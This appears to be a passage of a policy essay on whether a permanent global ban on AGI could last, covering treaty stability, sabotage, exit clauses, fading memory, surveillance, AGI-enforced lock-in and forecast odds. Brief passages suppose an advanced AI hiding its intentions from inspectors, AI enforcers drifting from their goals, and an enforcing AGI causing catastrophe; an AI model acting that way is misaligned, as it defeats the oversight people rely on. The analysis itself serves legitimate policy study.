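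The objection has some support in theory. Suppose, under the assumptions used above, that one of two states has a 73% chance of winning if both take the same precautions. Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that this state will keep to a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be at least 0.4 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The weaker state will do so only if the catastrophe would be at least 2.8 times as bad. The leader has less reason to take risks because it has a good chance of winning safely. Japan's exit from the naval treaty that limited it to a smaller fleet suggests that such resentment can last for years and then end an agreement.

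One remedy is to give every member the same limit and let the laggard catch up to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a slowdown, the leader waits while the follower develops at full speed until the two are level, and both then advance with safety research. The leader accepts this only if its lead is worth less than the reduction in risk. American officials have said they want to keep their lead, so they might refuse terms that would satisfy Beijing.

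China's position could also change. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think this response probably reflects current geopolitics, and that Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A government that fears AGI itself should mind less about being second in AI. But under a permanent ban, it would have to accept second place for ever, and a later government might be less afraid.

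### Pressure from companies

Some companies would press governments to keep a ban and others to break it. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected to slowing down.

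The leading developers might do reasonably well under a ban that let them keep selling existing models, since no newcomer could legally build a better one. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics already accuse the companies of seeking this kind of protection. But a permanent ban would destroy most of the future profits that investors are paying for, so the companies' support for a slowdown is weak evidence that they would support a ban. Companies that had fallen behind would have the most to gain from breaking the ban, because they have few existing sales to protect.

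Voluntary restraint would not be enough. Leicht and Singer warn that if even one major developer defected, the world would still face almost as much risk. They add that the president might be able to use antitrust law against companies that agreed to slow down together. A statutory ban would remove the antitrust problem and bind reluctant companies too. But it would also give all the companies a reason to lobby for looser limits, and that lobbying could weaken the ban considerably without anyone breaking it.

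### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could try to make defection fail instead of punishing it afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival powers would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one state dominance, starting with cyberattacks and going on to bomb data centres if necessary. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the relationship between the great powers.

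Sabotage has an advantage over later punishment because it works even if no one could punish the winner of a race. But it would have to be very reliable. With T = 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.95, threatened sabotage would need to succeed about 96% of the time to make compliance the better choice, even if a failed attempt at AGI left the defector no worse off than mutual defection.

Critics doubt that the threat of attack or sabotage could be so reliable. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a rival may not know how close a training project is to AGI, so it could strike too early or too late. The builder could bury its data centres or spread the work among many sites. Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres might also start a war, which makes the threat hard to believe.

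A treaty would answer part of this criticism by setting a clear limit, so governments would not have to guess which training runs could provoke an attack. The threat of attack would still weaken if algorithms improved enough for violators to use clusters too small to find or bomb. The threat also protects the great powers better than anyone else, since few smaller countries could credibly threaten to attack American or Chinese data centres.

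### Trade pressure

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that China will refuse an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Washington's main peaceful way to do this is through trade, including the supply of advanced chips.

Suppose a violator loses F in trade every year after it defects. Compliance is then stable if

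δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P + F)

With T = 10, a penalty of F = 1 lowers the required discount factor from 0.78 to 0.70. With T = 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty would have to be about 50, or 25 times the difference between R and P. Sanctions can therefore deter violations when the temptation is moderate, but not when the prospect is overwhelming wealth and power. An AGI owner might also no longer need the trade that sanctions would cut off.

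Trade pressure could be more useful for getting countries to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside the agreement in the chemicals it covers, and every UN member eventually joined. A coalition that controlled chip supplies could similarly restrict sales to countries outside a moratorium.

China would be harder to pressure than most countries. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that it has become less dependent on the American market and has shown it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. The United States also uses trade to pursue other goals. García Herrero's *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) reports that the September summit extended a trade truce by two months and left neither government intending to slow AI development. In December, Rhodium Group's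 *Recursive Self-Denial* said the United States could bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them firmly, and predicted something in between. If Washington sold China the chips as part of a trade deal, it would lose much of its power to demand a ban.

### Would an exit clause help?

Helfer warned that strict exit rules can keep countries out of an agreement or lead them to cheat, even though letting members withdraw seems to invite defection. Finke expects governments to want a way out of an AI agreement in particular, because their view of AI's risks and benefits could change quickly. A notice period shortens a defector's head start and so lowers the payoff from defecting (T in the prisoner's dilemma).

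This works only for governments willing to give notice. A government that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance would do better to stay in the treaty and build in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. Finke considers a case where members cannot switch off one another's chips. In that case, a government that violated the agreement would mainly damage its own reputation, and Finke points out that reputation matters less if countries with advanced AI no longer gain from trading with countries without it.

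Finke suggests requiring four months' notice before a member leaves, which is shorter than the notice period in roughly 70% of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau surveyed. A member could then leave and begin a forbidden training run within half a year. A longer period would give the other members more warning, as long as inspectors stayed until it ended.

A fixed end date, which an indefinite ban avoids, is riskier than a right to withdraw. If both sides in a prisoner's dilemma know which year will be the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it. Each then has no reason to comply in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments are rarely so calculating, but Finke expects developers to use the final years of a fixed term to prepare for its end.

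An exit clause would probably make a ban more stable among governments that fear AGI, because they would be more willing to sign and would rarely want to use the clause. It would do little to stop governments that expect to control AGI from defecting, though it might persuade some of them to leave openly.

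## Would later generations keep the ban?

Some later generations would probably keep the ban, but it would be permanent only if all of them did. Most people who propose a ban hope that a later generation will lift it. If each generation of 25 years had a 90% chance of keeping the ban, it would have a 35% chance of lasting 250 years and about a 1.5% chance of lasting 1,000. The real odds would change over time. The people who adopt a ban will be frightened of AI, but their grandchildren may not be, and people centuries later might keep it mostly out of habit.

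### The conditions for lifting a ban

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the exact test open but suggest what it might include. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they tackled, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on ASI. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and to the risk of someone using AI to seize power.

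They concede that keeping the treaty for as long as necessary "may not be practical". Leaders who suspected a secret project might decide that it was less risky to scrap the treaty and build artificial superintelligence themselves. In that case the ban would end because governments had lost confidence in it, even though AI was no safer.

Finke expects governments to raise a compute limit in steps and grades seven types of condition for raising it. A condition counts as accurate if it tracks the real level of risk, even when interested parties try to manipulate it.

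| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
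| Members agree on conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

Only progress in safety and preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and no one succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had lifted its ban after the first result would have overestimated how robust the system was.

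Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents on purpose. If the rules for a global AI project required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

Finke's own proposal postpones the choice by setting a five-year first term in which a new organisation would draft the conditions. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. Even a two-year extension would need the members' agreement, so a deadlock would end the ban.

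The data-centre bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the opposite default. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, so a deadlock would keep the halt in place. Congress has so far done little to restrain the industry (Cappelletti, 2026). How long a ban lasts may depend more on what happens when nobody can agree than on the wording of its conditions.

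If the ban is to be lifted once researchers meet a certain condition, and they could plausibly meet it, the ban is unlikely to be permanent. Suppose nobody can meet the condition for the first 20 years, and after that there is a 2% chance each year that somebody does. Even if nothing else threatened the ban, it would have a 45% chance of still being in force after 60 years and a 3% chance after 200. The possibility of deliberate lifting therefore adds almost nothing at first to the chance of the ban ending in a given year, but adds more later unless safety research stalls.

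### Smarter people as a way out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect any monitoring regime to fail eventually, and they also think it should not last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they guess that keeping humanity at its present level of competence indefinitely would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They would oppose doing so even without such control, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

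*If Anyone Builds It* favours ending the ban once biotechnology has produced much more intelligent researchers. It argues that scientists normally learn by trial and error, which won't work if the first serious error with ASI kills everyone, but that much smarter people might get it right at the first attempt. It does not expect human enhancement to keep pace with unrestrained AI, and its page *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* describes the technology as "still in its infancy". A ban would therefore have to come first, to give enhancement time to develop.

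If the first children with enhanced intelligence were born in 2035, they would start research careers around 2060. A ban adopted in 2027 with a 3% yearly risk of failure, roughly the rate for past arms treaties, would have about a 37% chance of lasting until then. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* agreed that dramatic enhancement was possible but could barely see a way to get any ban, let alone one that would stop reckless developers for a decade or two.

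This plan also depends on governments relaxing their bans on heritable gene editing. Parents could select among unedited embryos instead, but they could choose only from gene variants they already carry, so progress would be slower.

Enhanced people might conclude that alignment is even harder than their parents thought and never lift the ban. But a plan to produce people who can build ASI safely includes an eventual end to the ban.

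### The case for never

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to defending a permanent ban. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) argues that people should not build AI that is better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks: "Not now, perhaps not ever." He thinks narrower tools could supply nearly all the benefits people want. He compares a person trying to control ASI to a fern trying to control General Motors. The fern would gain little from a company bylaw requiring managers to do what it wanted.

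Finke cites Aguirre's essay as a proposal never to build certain systems, but Aguirre would let an international agency raise the compute limit if the agency judged this safe, with something close to mathematical proof. Aguirre also argues that people lose relatively little by waiting, because they can always build superintelligence later but could probably never undo it. Each generation could use this argument to wait a little longer, so a ban could last a very long time.

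Stop AI, an American protest group, wants governments to ban AGI permanently. It argues that no experiment could show that an AI smarter than all of humanity would stay safe forever. This is true, but no experiment could show that for any other technology either. If a ban rested on this standard, its supporters would never agree to lift it, though it could still end if people stopped accepting the standard.

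Some supporters of a permanent ban may not intend it to last forever. Cappelletti reports that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

### Could a temporary ban last by default?

Some critics of a pause expect the opposite problem, that governments would never lift a ban they had meant to be temporary. In 2023 one critic estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. One reason a ban might persist is that an advanced AI could hide its intentions even from careful inspectors, so they might never be able to prove it safe.

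Another obstacle to lifting a ban is the computing power that builds up during it. Suppose the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years during a ten-year ban, while restrictions limit improvements in methods to a factor of 1.5 a year. By the end, the same budget would pay for the equivalent of about 1,800 times as much training (32 × 58). A government might hesitate to allow that all at once, but it could raise the limit in steps, as Finke suggests. Tripling the limit each year would spread the increase over about seven years, so this obstacle seems manageable if governments want to lift the ban.

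People who do not fear an AI takeover could also keep the ban in place because they fear losing their jobs or dislike change. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist. Proof that an AI is aligned might satisfy Hinton but not the rest of such a coalition.

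Germany's nuclear phase-out, the usual example of a temporary halt becoming permanent, owed less to the halt than it seems. A large anti-nuclear movement had campaigned for a phase-out since the 1970s, and Germany passed a law to close its reactors in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government interrupted that policy in late 2010 by extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The policy was revived after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, first by a three-month halt and then by the Bundestag's vote in June, by 513 to 79, to close every reactor.

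The German case supports the claim that an organised movement can make a temporary halt permanent. Parliament had to pass a law to do so, so the case does not show that halts continue without further action. The policy then survived several elections, and even the energy crisis of 2022 delayed the last closures by only a few months. Operators have since been dismantling the reactors, which makes a return expensive. The MIRI draft would leave AI chips in service, so a government could resume training far more easily than Germany could restart its reactors.

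Other countries reversed similar policies after about a generation. Swedes voted to phase out nuclear power in a 1980 referendum, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. In 2010 their parliament voted to allow replacement reactors, by a margin of two votes. Belgium's nuclear phase-out law lasted 22 years. Extending a ban by default probably lowers the chance of repeal in its first decade or two, but there is little evidence that it does so after that.

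### When nobody remembers the danger

If AI never causes a catastrophe under the ban, later voters can't tell whether the ban prevented one or the danger was never real. Vaccination has a similar problem, because parents who have never seen measles may worry more about the vaccine than about the disease.

The best historical evidence on how quickly communities forget a danger comes from floods. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 Czech settlements founded over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods. They compared how high above the nearest watercourse people settled in the 25 years before each flood and in the generations after it. People built on higher ground in the first generation after a flood, but in the second they built about as close to the water as before. The researchers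 found no significant change in the third and fourth generations.

Fanta and colleagues conclude that flood memory depends on living witnesses. But in their control area, which was away from the Vltava river, new settlements also moved uphill, and by more than those near the river. That suggests that something besides the floods affected where people settled. Fanta and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have remembered the danger and decided that living near water was worth it. That would also be a bad sign for a ban on AI, since later generations could understand the risk and accept it.

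Over the centuries, new settlements near the Vltava tended to be built higher above the water. People may have learned slowly from repeated floods, or the low ground may already have been full. Later generations could not count on repeated disasters to teach them the value of a ban on AGI, because they might not recover from the first.

Other researchers assume a longer memory. A Strasbourg chronicler wrote that nobody alive in 1343 had seen or heard of the Rhine so high. From this, *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* inferred that such a flood came at most once in three generations, or about 100 years. The study did not test its assumption that people's memories went back that far.

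Data on citations and online attention suggest that memory fades in two stages. Researchers who compared scientific papers, patents, songs, films and athletes' biographies found that attention falls quickly while it depends on conversation, then slowly once it depends on records. In their model, the share of the original attention left after t years is

[(p − q) × exp(−(p + r)t) + r × exp(−qt)] / (p + r − q)

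Here p is the rate at which people stop talking about something, r the rate at which talk turns into records, and q the rate at which interest in the records fades. If these are, for illustration, 15%, 2% and 1% a year, half the attention is gone after five years and 89% after 25, but 5% remains after a century. The phase that depends on conversation lasted about 20 to 30 years for biographies and under six years for music.

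Clicks and citations are a weak guide to political support, since people can obey a law for centuries without thinking about it. If support for a ban faded the way clicks and citations do, forgetting would raise the hazard over the first generation or two and then stop raising it. A ban adopted because of experts' warnings might start out weaker than one adopted after an accident, since nobody would remember a disaster.

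People would lose more the longer the ban lasted. If AGI would have added one percentage point to yearly economic growth, people would be about 39% poorer after 50 years than without the ban, and 63% poorer after a century. Aguirre calls the delay in curing diseases "a real cost", and the families of patients who died of those diseases could blame the ban.

These losses might be less visible than critics expect. Under a worldwide ban, no country would have the wealth AGI could bring, so voters would have nothing to compare their lives with. The American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines lasted for decades without much public protest. The greater danger to the ban is probably that people would keep using the AI systems it allowed, and decades of useful and mostly harmless AI would make slightly better AI seem safe too. On balance, forgetting and forgone benefits seem likely to raise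 the risk of the ban ending for at least the first two generations.

### Taboos and institutions

Some prohibitions get stronger with age. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup they approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. By 2015, the figure was 56% in a Pew Research Center poll. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and each decade without use probably makes any future use more shocking.

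The taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it seems. In a 2015 survey, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. About 60% approved of a strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians. People may sincerely support a norm until they have a strong reason to break it.

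A taboo on AGI would also be harder to establish than the one on nuclear weapons. Hiroshima gave people images of what nuclear weapons do, and anyone can tell a nuclear explosion from a conventional one, but the line between legal and forbidden AI might be a number of arithmetic operations. A taboo would lower the risk of the ban ending, but it is more likely to form after a disaster than after a warning.

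Institutions with a stake in the ban could help keep it. Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet-level agency to enforce theirs, whose staff would have careers and a budget to defend. Congress rarely abolishes whole departments. But this agency would also review other advanced AI systems before release, so it would still have work, perhaps more of it, if Congress repealed the ban on ASI.

Enforcement can weaken while the institution survives, as Western monitoring of germ weapons did after 1972. An AI inspectorate that found no violations for 40 years would be an obvious target for budget cuts. Entrenched institutions probably make the ban less likely to lapse as it ages, but they may not prevent evasion, which could become easier.

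People forget the reasons for a ban faster than the ban becomes a tradition, so the most dangerous period may come after the founders have gone but before tradition takes hold. Suppose the hazard, or annual risk that the ban ends, is 1% for the first 25 years, while the founders are still in charge, and 2% for the next 75. After that, habit and taboo reduce it in proportion to 1/t², where t is the ban's age, which is fast enough to leave some chance that the ban never ends. The ban would then have a 17% chance of lasting a century and a 2% chance of lasting forever. If the hazard had stayed at 1% until year 100 and then fallen in the same way, the chances would be 37% and 14%. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how much a higher risk in the decades before a ban becomes a tradition could reduce its chance of lasting.

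### The Amish and Tokugawa Japan

The Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America, have for about a century refused to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid. Their numbers have roughly doubled every 20 years, to about 400,000, and most of their children choose to join the church as adults. They show that a community can turn down useful technology for several generations, even while its members see their neighbours using it.

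The Amish do this partly by adjusting their rules. Each local congregation decides what its members may use, and many allow compressed-air tools, batteries or solar panels, and rides in cars driven by others. Members who want more can leave or join a less strict church, so most who remain accept the rules. Dissenters could not leave a global ban, and some of them might be AI researchers. The Amish also depend on a larger society for hospitals and defence, and their rules still serve their purpose whatever that society invents.

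Tokugawa Japan is a more famous but weaker example. Japanese armies used guns in enormous numbers in the late sixteenth century. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan's rulers then largely abandoned them for more than two centuries, restricting production because samurai preferred swords and disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill them.

Historians have since challenged much of this account. The shoguns regulated guns but never banned them, and regional lords kept stocks. David Howell found that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to drive off boars and deer. Japan also fought no major wars between the 1630s and the 1850s. This long peace gave its armies little reason to improve their guns, and it explains most of what Perrin attributed to restraint.

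After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and its rivals began buying modern weapons within a few years, and two centuries of custom did little to slow them. A worldwide AI ban would face no such outside threat, but a single country that secretly broke it could have the same effect. Long habit probably makes a ban less likely to fail while nobody has much reason to break it, but it may offer little protection once a rival has advanced AI.

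## Would a permanent ban need a world government, or AI to enforce it?

A permanent ban would probably need surveillance in every country if AGI became cheap enough for small groups to build. Whether that would take a world government depends on how many countries resisted. AGI would be the most reliable enforcer, but building it would break the ban.

### The argument for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could close physics departments, but somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it, and a few people would destroy cities whatever the punishment. Bostrom concludes that governments would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks during preparation.

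In 2023 a critic of long AI pauses used similar reasoning about AI. For a permanent ban, the argument has four premises:

1. AGI will eventually become cheap to build.
2. Once it is cheap, many people will be able to build it, and some will try.
3. Only constant surveillance could stop all of them.
4. Some governments would refuse to watch their people so closely, so somebody would have to force them.

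If all four are true, a permanent ban needs worldwide surveillance and an authority able to impose it. The critic thought keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state.

In Bostrom's example of such surveillance, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings as they arrive, and human officers review anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He does not say whether it would be worth having, and warns that it could protect despots from rebellion.

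### Testing the premises

The first premise holds if algorithms and chips keep improving. But AGI could stay expensive if a ban stopped nearly all AI research, or if AGI needs a large amount of computing however good the algorithms get. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, questions whether technology must keep advancing. That objection is stronger for AI than for technology in general, because a ban would aim to stop the advance. Bostrom supports discouraging some dangerous research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, but expects this mostly to buy time.

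The same reply disputes the second premise on the grounds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is less reassuring for AI, because someone who blows up a city has to want destruction, whereas someone who builds AGI may want money or a cure for a sick child and sincerely believe the system is safe. However, prison deters people with these ordinary motives, because they hope to enjoy the results.

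Inspectors would need to become more reliable as the number of capable people grew. Suppose each person or group able to build AGI has a 0.1% chance of trying in any year, and every attempt that inspectors miss succeeds. To keep the yearly risk of evasion at about 1%, they would have to stop this share of attempts:

| People or groups able to build AGI | Attempts per year | Share inspectors must stop |
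|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.999% |

Even inspectors that reliable could not make the ban permanent, because the yearly risk would not be falling.

The third premise is the weakest, at least while training takes a long time. Bostrom notes that surveillance works better when the forbidden activity is slow, visible and easy to tell from legal activity. Training is slow on a small cluster, though it looks much like other computing. If inspectors had a 10% chance each week of finding an illegal run, they would catch 99.6% of runs that lasted a year but only 10% of those that lasted a week. Random inspections could therefore replace constant surveillance until better methods or chips shortened training runs.

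Governments could monitor computers instead of people, for instance by requiring chips that block forbidden training. That would be far less intrusive than a camera around everyone's neck. But if the chips reported what every home computer was doing, they would still reveal a lot about the owners.

### How long narrower controls could work

Scher and colleagues think their treaty could work without watching the whole population, because inspectors would only have to track specialised chips and a fairly small number of researchers. They accept that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest limiting them by law, sharing control among countries and making the system transparent. They also think the current race carries a much greater risk of tyranny, since an aligned ASI might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

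Scher and colleagues' reply is persuasive for the period they have in mind, "potentially decades". It is not meant to cover a permanent ban, and it would fail once home computers became dangerous, because they oppose monitoring those. They disagree with the critic less than it seems, because the critic mainly predicted a police state after the first few decades.

To be safe, governments would need to start preparing to monitor home computers before those computers became dangerous, because Bostrom expects a system of universal surveillance to take many years to build. They could build it early and leave most of it switched off, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could turn it on. One possible safeguard is to design the system so that several independent bodies must consent before anyone can use it.

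Some defenders of a pause reply instead that countries would give up the ban before they accepted a police state. This seems likely in democracies. If they are right, a long ban that needed a police state to enforce it would lapse rather than lead to tyranny.

### Would it take a world government?

Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence mainly as a problem between states. A government that can watch all its citizens may still want to build the banned AI itself, and better control at home might make conflict between states worse. A ban would therefore need cooperation among a few powerful governments at first. If AGI became cheap to build, the ban would also need every government to police its own people, since violators could move to any country that refused.

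The authority Bostrom has in mind could be much narrower than a full world government. It would have to settle disputes that threatened civilisation but could leave most other matters to individual countries. A single dominant superpower could also serve as this authority. The council led by the United States and China in the MIRI draft would be a modest version of it, if the two countries could make everyone else comply.

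*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports his view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to imagine the danger, but if progress is gradual, they will be able to see it in existing systems. This is a good reason to think a ban could start without a world government. It is weaker evidence that a ban could last indefinitely, because the two countries would have to keep cooperating for centuries, through changes of leader and probably of political system.

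A world government would remove the danger of a rival state building AGI first, but it could still change its mind, split in a civil war or fall to a faction that wanted AGI. Bostrom warns that it would create a single point of failure. So even a world government would need some way to keep its goals from changing.

### How AGI could keep a ban in place

Lock-in means that an institution or set of values persists for a very long time with little chance of change. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in possible, perhaps for millions or even trillions of years. One example they give of a goal AGI could preserve is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

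They first consider why human governments have not lasted that long. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan thought succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But ageing may matter less than this suggests. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Governments also depend on soldiers and officials, who may disagree with them and join a coup. Other governments fall to foreign enemies, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years.

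An institution run by AGI could avoid most of this:

- **Remembering the goal.** The institution could store whole artificial minds that understood what the founders wanted. Digital error correction would prevent small copying mistakes, and copies in many places would survive local disasters.
- **Interpreting it.** When a new situation arose, the institution could start an original copy and ask for its judgement. It could also reset working systems regularly, before experience changed their values.
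- **Enforcing it.** AGI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel. If the institution already had overwhelming military and economic power, they could also watch anyone who might threaten it.

Majority voting could make such an institution more stable than a human one. Suppose five AI judges each have an independent 1% chance per year of drifting from the original goal, and the institution resets them every year. The chance that at least three drift in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. With eleven judges, the chance that at least six do is about 1 in 2 billion. If the institution kept adding judges, this part of the yearly risk could fall fast enough for a permanent ban to remain possible. But copies of one system may share the same flaw, in which case adding more would help much less.

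Finnveden and colleagues consider stability for millions of years on Earth especially plausible, because a society willing to stagnate would meet few new situations that might change its values. They are less sure that AGI systems would keep their goals while learning about a changing world. They argue that lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely people are to choose it. Holden Karnofsky had relied on a similar idea, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) he called it a weak point of his argument and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

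### Building the thing the ban forbids

AGI could in principle enforce a permanent ban on ASI. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution run by human-level AI might have to forbid anything more capable, since a superior system could threaten it. But AGI could not enforce a ban on AGI, because its own existence would violate the ban.

The institution would also have to trust its AGI with overwhelming force. Finnveden and colleagues think this would require solving only an easier version of the alignment problem, because human-level systems would be enough and the institution could test them for as long as it liked. But if governments could align AGI that well, many of them would see little reason to ban it. And if they were wrong to think they had aligned it, the AGI enforcing the ban might cause the catastrophe that the ban was supposed to prevent.

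### Could weaker AI do the work?

AI below the threshold could do much of the inspecting. It could search chip records for signs of training, compare satellite images with reported power use and read research papers for forbidden methods. Finnveden and colleagues think AI that remained well below human level in some areas might be enough even for extreme stability, though they don't develop this case in detail.

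False alarms would not necessarily make mass surveillance unworkable. If AI monitored 8 billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, officers would have 8,000 false alarms a day to review. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, they would have 800,000, which would require a large but feasible police force.

Missed violations are a harder problem. To recognise an unfamiliar route to AGI, an inspector might need much the same skill as the researcher who found it, and the ban would limit how much of that skill AI could have. Violators could also use the permitted AI to hide their work. Letting only governments run the most capable AI systems the ban allows could give inspectors an advantage, but those systems might be a small improvement away from AGI.

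Weaker AI would also leave people to choose the rules, command the police and hand over power to successors who might think differently. It could therefore considerably reduce the risk that someone evades the ban, but do much less to prevent the ban from lapsing.

### Is a world without AGI a catastrophe?

Some people who fear AI would still regard a permanent ban as a disaster. Bostrom says that stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, by which he means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. His claim is about halting nearly all invention, so it applies to an AGI ban only if most further progress depends on AGI, or if enforcing the ban means stopping much of science as well.

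Bostrom is open to giving up some individual technologies. He discusses a case in which physicists in the 1940s found a 1% chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, and a footnote adds, "And if 10 years, why not permanently."

His later work makes a permanent ban look much worse for people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

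(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it.

These results depend heavily on counting only the life-years of people who already exist. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the paper leaves out other important considerations, including an analysis aimed at reducing existential risk. His 2003 work showed that someone who gives equal weight to future generations could accept a very long delay for a small reduction in that risk. But if the delay never ended, they would lose whatever AGI could add to the future.

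Critics reject the conclusion. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another objection is that people care about things life-years don't measure, such as their children's happiness and living in a world they understand. A third is that people would lose fairly little by never building AGI if Aguirre is right about how much narrower tools could do.

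Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban to last only until there are much smarter researchers. They don't think people must either race ahead or stay on one planet forever, and they argue in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that people can reach an equally bright future by a safer route.

### Who would build such a regime?

Few people seem to hold values that would lead them to deliberately build a permanent regime. Those who care mainly about people alive today would want a short delay, unless they thought AGI was almost certain to kill everyone. Those who care mainly about the distant future might accept a delay of centuries but would usually want it to end. The most natural supporters are people who think AGI can never be safe or who prefer a world without it, and they would also have to accept worldwide policing.

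The regime might still emerge without anyone planning it. Bostrom suggests that societies could drift into near-total surveillance because it is cheap and convenient, or adopt it in a hurry after a few cities are destroyed. He thinks the will to take strong preventive action may never appear without such a disaster. A government that already watched everyone could start looking for illegal AI at little extra cost.

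A ruler with that much power would have a strong reason to break the ban. AGI could supply loyal soldiers and officials who never died, and perhaps treatments that kept the ruler alive. If no rival state remained to inspect the world government, it could secretly build AGI while still forbidding everyone else to do so.

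## What probability should a forecaster give to a ban that never ends?

A forecaster should probably give less than 1% to a future in which a global ban prevents AGI from ever being built. For that to happen, governments would have to adopt a ban before anyone built AGI, the ban would have to cover every capable actor and work at first, and it would then have to hold forever.

### Three factors

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 10% chance of adoption, a 50% chance that an adopted ban works at first, and a 5% chance that a working ban never fails:

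10% × 50% × 5% = 0.25%, or 1 in 400

A 5% chance that the ban never ends corresponds to a constant 1.9% risk each year that it fails, assuming a 0.1% chance each year that humanity ends or AGI becomes impossible to build.

Doubling any factor doubles the answer, so the factor that matters most is the one with the widest range of plausible values. This table changes one factor at a time:

| Factor | Low value | High value | Result at low value | Result at high value |
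|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt a ban before AGI exists | 2% | 40% | 0.05% | 1% |
| It covers every capable actor and works at first | 20% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
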